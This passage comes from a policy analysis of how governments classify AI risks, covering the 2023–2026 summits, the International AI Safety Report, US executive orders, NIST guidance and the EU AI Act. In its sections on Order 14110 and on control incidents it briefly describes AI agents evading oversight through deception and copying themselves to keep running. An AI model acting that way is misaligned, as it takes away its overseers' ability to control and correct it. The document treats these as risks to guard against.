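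France hosted the next summit, the AI Action Summit, which had a wider agenda. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) focused on access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The statement praised the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but set no thresholds. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported that the meeting had sidelined discussion of AI's risks.

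Britain and the United States both refused to sign the statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain's refusal is poor evidence that its ministers had lost interest in large-scale risks, since they were partly complaining that the statement included too little about those risks.

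India called the fourth meeting the AI Impact Summit. The New Delhi declaration presents secure and robust AI mainly as a way to build trust and gain economic benefits, and does not take up the severe-risk thresholds from Seoul. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed it, probably because it committed them to so little. Britain had invited countries to a meeting about safety, while France and India wanted to discuss investment, development and access. The declining attention to catastrophic risk in these texts reflects the hosts' aims and the growing range of participants more than it reflects expert opinion.

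### The International AI Safety Report

Countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a scientific assessment, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. An interim version with contributions from 75 experts came out in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page for the first full edition, credits 100 experts and an advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the UN and the EU. A second edition followed in February 2026.

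Bengio's team sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to how the harm comes about. If a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's computers and hold its records to ransom, that is malicious use. If a program that helps hospitals read scans misses a tumour, that is a malfunction. If every hospital depends on the same program and it stops working one morning, the harm to patients across the country comes from a systemic risk, even if the program had worked well for years and nobody misused it.

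| Group | Interim report, 2024 | First edition, 2025 | Second edition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, dangerous science | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | Fake content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Faulty products, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
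| Systemic risks | Jobs, global AI divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | The same six | Jobs, human autonomy |

The experts classed loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliable products. This treats it as an extreme engineering failure, much as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did with its cleaning robot. The category suits a system that resists correction, but it is a poorer fit for the gradual loss of control described in the British discussion paper, in which people might hand over too many decisions to software that works perfectly. The human autonomy category, added in 2026, partly covers that case.

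The categories barely changed between the interim report and the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition covered only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities, so it dropped bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide as separate categories. It did not claim that these older problems had been solved. As a result of the narrower scope, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control made up three of the eight categories in 2026, compared with three of 13 in 2025, although all three had been there from the start.

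The evidence within these categories changed more than the categories' names did. The 2025 edition cited a test in which specialists preferred an OpenAI model's plans for producing biological and chemical threats to plans by experts with doctorates 72 percent of the time. By the 2026 edition, several developers had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make such weapons. The science office had also used the phrase "could not rule out" in Annex A, but it was describing systems that nobody had built, while the developers were describing tests of existing models. *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management, identified deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks as the areas of growing concern in the 2026 edition.

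Experts remained divided on loss of control. According to the 2025 edition, some thought it implausible, some likely, and others only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. The report is a reliable guide to the range of informed opinion, but its contributors were not polled, so readers cannot tell how many held each view.

Governments supported the *International AI Safety Report* without committing to follow it, and Britain provided much of its staff. Its November 2025 update lists eight people at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, as the report's secretariat. The update also credits Marietje Schaake, by then at Stanford University, who as a member of the European Parliament in 2016 had proposed deleting the recital on AI and human survival. Her involvement suggests that people who had wanted such claims out of a legal text could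 work on an assessment that examined them. It does not show that she had changed her mind about extinction, since the report covers many other subjects.

### From safety to security

Britain had announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit as a public body that would test advanced models. The government said the institute would examine all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme possibility that humanity loses control of AI completely. Its initial remit therefore covered almost the full range of risks in the discussion paper.

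On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris AI summit ended, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Kyle presented the change as a way to protect citizens from people who would use AI against them, and as part of the government's plan for economic growth.

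Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which removed a subject from the institute's original remit, but it is closer to the truth for the larger risks. The research agenda that the institute published that May still included loss of control and AI's influence over people. The institute's work therefore covered more than threats from hostile people, despite what the new name might suggest, because a model could escape human oversight without anyone hostile being involved.

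The case for specialising is reasonable, because testing whether a model can help to make a pathogen requires scarce scientists and classified knowledge that few other bodies have, and Britain already had regulators for equality and data protection. The case is weaker if bias and control problems share a technical cause. In its 2023 discussion paper, the UK government described discrimination by a model as "a kind of alignment problem", because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Researchers who learn to find one kind of unintended behaviour may therefore learn something about the other.

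British policy still covered bias after it left the institute's remit. The 2023 white paper made fairness one of the five principles that regulators were to apply, and the Equality Act still covered lenders and employers whose software discriminated. Those regulators can act on a particular lending or hiring decision but, unlike the institute, they do not routinely test the most capable models before release.

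## US executive orders and agency documents, 2023 to 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It covered more kinds of AI risk than any earlier presidential order, including discriminatory lending and models that deceive their overseers. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration then dropped some of the order's risk categories, kept others and added a few of its own.

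### The dangers in Executive Order 14110

The opening lines of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Biden administration, 2023) list fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security. Most of these had appeared in earlier American documents. The larger change was the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" is an export-control term for technology with both civilian and military uses.

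To meet the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally without human labels, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Finally, it had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order gave three examples of such a threat:

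- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, presumably because users sometimes get around safeguards.

In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council described machines beyond human control and advised that the idea should have little effect on policy. In 2023, the White House put a modest version of the idea into Executive Order 14110's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which carried duties for companies. The definition's third example of a dangerous capability was evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. A model that hides its mistakes from its developers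 could fit that example without threatening anyone's survival, and officials did not have to predict when general AI would arrive.

### The reporting threshold

Nobody can know before training whether a model will help people make weapons, so officials used training compute as a temporary proxy for that risk. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better standard, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second.

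A cluster of that size would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. Real clusters run well below their maximum speed, so a training run would take longer. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when Biden signed the order, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. That is a fifth of the threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

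Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release the model. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Critics thought this stretched a law meant for wartime supplies.

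Compute is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a small model trained on the right data might be more useful to a weapon-maker than a large general-purpose one. The lower threshold for biological models partly addressed this problem, but the definition also required at least tens of billions of parameters, so it could exclude a very capable small model.

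The reporting requirement made sense only if the dangers might be real, so it departed from the council's 2016 view that policy should be almost the same whether or not they were.

### Civil rights, workers and privacy

Most of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with other subjects, and it applied mainly to the government itself, according to AGORA's summary. Biden told the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and policing, which the council had also discussed in 2016. He asked the housing department for guidance on tenant-screening software. He also asked the health department for a plan on the use of algorithms in public benefits, and asked the agriculture department to issue guidance on it to the officials who run its programmes.

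On work, the Labor Department had to publish principles for employers covering lost jobs, working conditions and the data that employers collect about staff. It had to tell employers who use AI to monitor people that they must still pay them for all the hours they work. On privacy, the budget office had to find out which personal information agencies were buying from data brokers. NIST had to explain how to judge claims about differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's records.

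These instructions led to reports and guidance more often than enforceable rules. The requirement to report on dual-use models was one of the few parts of the order that placed a new obligation directly on AI developers.

### NIST's twelve generative AI risks

The order also told NIST to write a companion to its 2023 risk management framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. NIST published this generative AI profile in July 2024. It named twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

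| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for making such weapons |
| Confabulation | False statements that a model presents confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, or correct guesses about it |
| Environmental impacts | Energy used to train and run models |
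| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, and outputs that are too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional attachment, treating a model as human |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation on a large scale |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on the models themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child abuse images and fake sexual images of real people |
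| Value chain and component integration | Outside data or software that nobody has checked properly |

Weapons come first only because the risks are in alphabetical order. In 2017, only the European Parliament had listed emotional attachment as a risk. It became an official US concern after millions of people started talking to chatbots.

The profile omits evasion of human control, though the order that commissioned it named that risk. NIST explained that it had considered only risks with existing evidence and had left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Ryan Hagemann had recommended much the same rule to the White House in 2016. However, NIST did not require the evidence to show a large danger. In the studies it cited on biological weapons, models offered little more help than a search engine. NIST included weapons because researchers had run tests, even though the results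 were mostly reassuring. By contrast, few researchers had yet tested whether models deceive their overseers.

### Rights, safety and "high-impact" uses

In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget sorted AI risks by use and told agencies to identify two kinds of AI in their own work. A system was rights-impacting if an agency relied on it for decisions that significantly affected someone's civil rights, privacy, opportunities or access to public services. Software that flags a benefit claim as fraudulent is an example. A system was safety-impacting if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Software that controls a dam is an example.

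Agencies had until December 2024 to test safety-impacting and rights-impacting systems under realistic conditions, assess their effects and monitor them. If they could not, they had to stop using the system or obtain a waiver or extension. For rights-impacting systems, agencies also had to look for discrimination, consult the people affected and, where practicable, let them opt out in favour of a human. The two categories are separate because a person refused a benefit needs a way to appeal, which is unnecessary for software that controls a dam.

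In April 2025, the Trump administration's budget office merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into a single "high-impact" category. The new category still covered decisions with significant effects on civil rights, privacy, health, safety or critical infrastructure, and agencies still had to test systems, assess their effects and offer human review or appeals. But the office no longer required agencies to let people opt out of AI decisions or to check separately for discrimination, and it removed the environment from the list of things a system might harm. It gave agencies a year to comply.

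The change was smaller than the administration's language about Biden's policies would suggest. Officials who wanted agencies to use more AI still had practical reasons to keep the safeguards, because a faulty benefits system embarrasses the administration that runs it.

### The revocation and its reasons

CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of the federal AI statute, records that Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, along with many of Biden's other orders. The revocation did not cancel everything agencies had done under Order 14110. Three days later, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2025), Trump told his advisers to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that had followed from it. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed requiring companies to report every quarter, but it never finalized the rule.

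The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised the repeal, saying that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Once in office, Trump wanted American dominance in AI and systems free from ideological bias. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called the earlier policies "overreaching and harmful".

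These objections concern how much Biden regulated and the values behind it. They include no finding that models had become less useful to weapon-makers or that lenders' software had stopped discriminating. The complaint about the burden on companies also applied poorly to much of the order, which mostly assigned work to government departments. It applied better to the reporting duty, though only a few very large companies could afford training runs above the threshold.

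Civil rights groups and trade unions objected that the new administration was letting technology companies set policy at the expense of workers and people subject to unfair automated decisions. As the White House prepared its AI strategy in July 2025, dozens of these groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan".

### What the Action Plan removed and what it kept

The White House released America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the plan presented winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative. In the plan, the White House told NIST to revise its framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

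The same plan warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks through cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. It called for testing frontier models and screening customers who order synthetic DNA. It acknowledged that engineers poorly understand how the most advanced models work, and called for research on how to control them. It still discussed workers and deepfakes, but mainly to argue for training programmes and better rules of evidence in court.

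The administration defended the deletions as a way to protect free speech and keep political agendas out of AI. This argument is somewhat persuasive for misinformation, because officials who decide what is false could suppress legitimate opinions. It is much less persuasive for climate change, because a company doesn't restrict anyone's speech by measuring how much electricity its model uses.

The White House's instruction on diversity may also remove less than it seems to. NIST's framework recommends diverse teams, but it separately lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", as a trait of trustworthy AI, and the White House did not tell NIST to delete that trait. The White House also mentioned only the framework in its instruction, whereas much of NIST's material on false information and energy use is in the generative AI profile.

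On the same day, Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House's later fact sheet describes it as keeping the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". "Bias" therefore stayed on the American list of AI risks, but with a different meaning. In 2023, it meant mainly that a lender's software might treat Black applicants worse than white ones, whereas in the 2025 order it meant that a chatbot might favour progressive opinions. The order gave efforts to correct for race or sex as examples of the problem.

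### Whether NIST has revised its framework

NIST does not appear to have issued the revision by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the instruction. In August 2026, its web edition of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) still carried a notice that a revision was in progress, followed by the list of subjects it had to remove. NIST announced no finished version that autumn. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on 30 September 2026, still linked to the framework under its old name.

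Companies could therefore keep using the 2023 text, including its advice to stop development when catastrophic risks are present. The notice may still have influenced them, since a company that sells to the government has little reason to base its procedures on passages that NIST has promised to delete.

### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models. In June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its own institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". According to the announcement, the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

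The removals began before the institute was renamed. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a revised agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness and included a request to work on reducing ideological bias.

"Demonstrable" is a reasonable standard for a testing body, which can measure whether a model finds software flaws. But the standard can also delay work on a danger until somebody has demonstrated it. The examples given in June 2025 did not include loss of control, although the White House asked for research on controlling AI in July.

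### Early access to frontier models

In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He opened it by praising his administration for removing constraints on developers, then acknowledged that advanced AI creates new national security problems. The order mainly addresses attacks on government and private computers, foreign theft of American intellectual property, and criminal use of AI to break into systems. It contains no provisions on biological weapons, discrimination, jobs or models that evade human control.

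Trump told the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to build classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director would then decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They could also help choose partners who would use it to strengthen critical infrastructure before its public release. In the same order, Trump named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that needed better defences.

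The two presidents approached the same companies differently:

| | Order 14110, 2023 | Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | Operations used in training | Performance in classified hacking tests |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Early access to the model |
| Duty on developers | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Dangers behind the rule | Weapons, cyberattack, evading control | Cyberattack |

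Testing a model's abilities directly avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, which is that it can miss a small but dangerous model. But outsiders can't check a secret test, and developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule. Trump also stated that nothing in that part of the order authorised mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access. The cut favoured developers because three months is a long delay in a fast-moving market. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the final text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, so officials had settled most of the wording by then.

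The agencies kept the resulting framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), written in September, AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish it. They did not object to reviewing frontier models, but they wanted officials to develop the rules openly and make them public. Keeping the tests secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train a model to score badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the terms on which companies hand over their models, which the government could publish separately.

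### The White House Accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), the companies promised four layers of protection for frontier models: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The newspaper also reported that federal legislation might follow.

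Those layers specify who checks a model but not which harms to look for. An auditor could examine a company's defences against hackers, ignore whether its model could help someone make weapons, and the review would still count as an audit. The accord is therefore much weaker evidence about risk categories than Order 14110, which names three dangers.

Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance presented the administration's preference for working with AI companies, instead of regulating them, as a strength. Basu (2026) was more sceptical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summing up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

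The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. There is still no penalty for missing the deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies will settle standards for internal controls and arrange board reviews in January.

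The companies must therefore hire auditors before agreeing on the standards that the auditors will presumably apply, and they will choose and pay those auditors themselves. Public companies also choose and pay their accountants, but the law gives accountants detailed standards and punishes false accounts. The accord so far has neither detailed standards nor penalties. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, which fits with the June order's attention to security.

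### A new name for AI

Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on the same day as the accord. The order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) explains that the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence and lets older documents keep their titles. Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

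Trump called the new term "much more accurate" but said the technology might sometimes be "too super". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found some agencies still writing "AI" in December. It also quoted Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who used "superintelligence" in its older sense to warn that people might lose control of machines that improve themselves.

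In 2016, the council used "superintelligence" for machines far beyond human ability, but a decade later the federal government was using it for a bank's customer service software. The change adds no risk category, but it makes American documents harder to search, since a title from late 2026 that mentions "super intelligence" may be about credit checks.

Risks that have largely disappeared from presidential orders can remain in documents that apply existing law. For example, guidance for bank examiners from the OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks, covers the use of "Super Intelligence" in lending, payments and fraud detection. Its topics include privacy, outside suppliers, cybersecurity and human oversight. No section has discrimination in its title, but the one on compliance may cover it, because lenders still have to obey fair-lending law.

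### Loss of control returns as an incident

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary advice for organisations that train and test powerful AI agents (systems that take actions to pursue a goal). It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine the limits of its task or the measures that ensure human oversight.

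The agencies do not count a case as a control incident if an attacker tricked the agent, because they treat the agent's actions as instructed. For example, an agent testing a company's software might copy itself to another computer so that it can keep running. This would be a control incident if the agent did it unprompted, but a cybersecurity problem if a hacker planted the command. The category is wider than hacking, since an unauthorised payment or a message to an outsider could also qualify.

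The ten recommended practices are based on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the systems around them. Developers should restrict an agent's access, watch for channels it could use to copy a model, and be able to shut it down quickly. They should also record near misses, a practice for which the council praised airlines in 2016. After an incident, they should inform the people affected, the government and the public.

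This is close to the third danger in Biden's Order 14110, but the agencies define an observable event rather than an ability that a model might have. Their definition does not depend on deception. It also covers minor incidents, and the agencies left a system for scoring severity to future work. The guidance shows that three security and standards bodies thought uninstructed actions were common or serious enough to need their own procedures, but it does not show that they expect a catastrophe.

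In November, NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 people on attacks against AI systems and on harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A week later, NIST released a draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). It classifies attacks on AI agents by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, among other things, so it does not cover harm that an agent causes without being attacked. On 24 November, NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability that a person gains from using a model.

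### How long executive categories last

Order 14110 was in force for less than 15 months, and a later president could revoke Trump's orders just as easily. Agency documents change more slowly because staff have to write a replacement and may ask for comments on it. An executive order is therefore good evidence of what one administration wanted, but not of what the government will do in five years.

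The removal of a category is poor evidence of how serious the risk is. The Trump administration dropped disinformation in 2025, citing censorship concerns, even though AI had made convincing fakes cheaper to produce. The categories that survived are more informative. Biden and Trump disagreed about most other AI policy, but both treated AI-assisted cyberattacks and CBRN weapons as national security risks. This suggests that those risks were not listed because of one party's ideology alone, although both administrations took advice from many of the same security officials and companies.

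The table compares the council's 2016 report and Order 14110 with the position in 2026. The last column includes 2025 documents that nothing later replaced. A risk may be missing from the June 2026 order only because the order was about cybersecurity.

| Category | 2016 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Yes | Yes, own section | Within the budget office's "high-impact" category; absent from the June order |
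| Ideological bias in models | No | No | Yes, from the July 2025 order |
| Privacy | In passing | Yes, own section | Within "high-impact" and in bank guidance |
| Jobs and workers | Yes | Yes, own section | In the 2025 Action Plan, mainly as training |
| Disinformation | No | Yes | NIST under orders to remove "misinformation" |
| Climate and environment | No section | Mainly as a problem AI could help to solve; NIST added AI's own impact in 2024 | NIST under orders to remove "climate change" |
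| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes, the main subject of the June order |
| CBRN weapons | No | Yes | In the 2025 Action Plan; absent from the June order |
| Evading human control | Small examples; the large danger set aside | Yes | Yes, as "control incidents" in voluntary guidance |
| Human extinction | Described and set aside | No category | No category |

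## How statutes define systemic and catastrophic risk

The EU's AI Act defines large-scale risk in general terms and leaves officials and developers to work out the details. Laws in California and New York instead set minimum thresholds for casualties and dollar losses. A disaster can therefore meet one law's definition but not another's.

### The AI Act before general-purpose models

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it kept the white paper's idea that risk depends mainly on how people use a system. It sorted uses into four tiers:

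| Tier | Examples | What the proposal required |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring by public authorities, some kinds of manipulation | A ban |
| High-risk | Hiring, credit scoring, border control, safety parts of machines | Testing, documentation and human oversight |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | Nothing new |

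The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no category for general-purpose models, although OpenAI had released one, GPT-3, in 2020. A small firm that built a tool for sorting job applications on top of such a model would have had to document how the tool worked and what data was used to train it, but only the model's developer would have had that information.

The Council took up the problem first. In November 2021, Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed leaving general-purpose systems outside the Act unless someone put them to a regulated use. By December 2022, the Council had reversed this and agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use. Developers could avoid these requirements by ruling out all such uses in the instructions. The Council adopted this position six days after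 OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of the drafting predated the release.

In June 2023 the European Parliament went further, proposing that developers of all "foundation models", its term for general-purpose models, identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Like the Council's proposal, Parliament's had no separate tier for the most capable models.

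The EU AI Act's "systemic risk" tier for general-purpose models emerged in the final negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on foundation models and suggested codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with the American developers. The deal reached on 9 December gave developers of all general-purpose models some duties on documentation and copyright, and reserved the heavier duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The tier was partly a compromise that let negotiators regulate the most powerful models while sparing most smaller developers the heavier duties.

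### Systemic risk in the final text

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines systemic risk in Article 3(65). The definition has three parts:

- The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
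- It must be able to spread at scale through the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

A model that writes working attack code for anyone who asks could pass that ability to hundreds of apps. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't say how large a "significant" impact is. Its requirement that a risk be specific to advanced models excludes the most risks. Discrimination against job applicants, for example, may do enormous harm, but a simple program can also discriminate, so the harm isn't specific to advanced models.

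Recital 110 gives examples. A recital explains what lawmakers meant and can guide a court, but it creates no duties of its own. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, quote it in full. It begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then turns to risks that "international approaches" had identified:

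- easier access to CBRN weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and loss of privacy
- a chain reaction that could affect an entire city

The recital also repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control", so wording from a non-binding statement entered an EU law within a year.

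Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. GPT-4 was above the European threshold but below the American one.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold but can argue that its model is an exception to the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. Developers of designated models must test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

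*Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) argued that the threshold for systemic risk was much too high. Larger training runs have since weakened this objection. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold. The objection still applies to small models with one dangerous speciality, which avoid the duties unless the Commission notices them.

### Four risks in the Code of Practice

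Developers still needed to know which systemic risks to test for. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or in some other way. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Meta refused.

Signatories must always assess four specified risks, which Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also lists:

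- **CBRN:** a model helps someone to make or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model makes sophisticated cyberattacks possible, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

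The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including the automation of AI research and large-scale discrimination. The drafters later treated automated research as a possible source of risk instead of a risk in itself. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had also moved discrimination to a list of further risks for developers to consider, which left four on the main list.

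The final code still requires signatories to look for other risks to fundamental rights and to society, and its examples include discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentrated power. But each company decides whether such a risk from its own model is systemic. If a company finds no systemic risk of discrimination, the code requires no further work on it, whereas the assessment for biological weapons is mandatory.

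In February 2025, Raman and colleagues added discrimination to their list of intolerable risks, citing the code's second draft. A month later, the code's drafters narrowed their own list.

The drafters' criteria for a systemic risk help explain the choice. According to Chin, they include dependence on advanced capabilities, high velocity, cascading effects, difficulty of reversal and asymmetric impact, meaning that a few people or events can do great damage. A pathogen fits all of these. Unfair hiring usually builds up slowly and does not require an advanced model. Europe also had equality laws and the Act's high-risk tier to address unfair hiring.

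The emphasis on speed is harder to justify, because Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 academic works and concluded that systemic risks tend to be cumulative, not sudden. They found 13 categories, including discrimination, economic disruption, environmental damage and concentrated power. This shows that researchers use "systemic" more broadly than the code does, but not that every category is equally serious. Uuk and colleagues did not judge how plausible any of the risks were, and they took some of their search terms from the AI Act.

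### The Act after the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition of systemic risk or the 10^25 threshold. Its most important change was to delay the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

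The duties on systemic risk began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Systemic risk was missing from the 2021 proposal, but the duties on it took effect more than two years before those on the uses that the Commission had originally set out to regulate.

The amendments also extended the list of prohibited practices, which was still growing to cover harms to individuals as well as to society. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to do so and the company has not installed reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers pointed to the spread of "nudification" apps, whose victims are mostly women.

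Lawmakers also let more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, but said the companies had no obligation to look for it. They removed the Commission's power to approve the Code of Practice through a binding act, and explained that such codes have "limited legal effect". The four specified risks therefore remain in a voluntary code.

### California sets numbers

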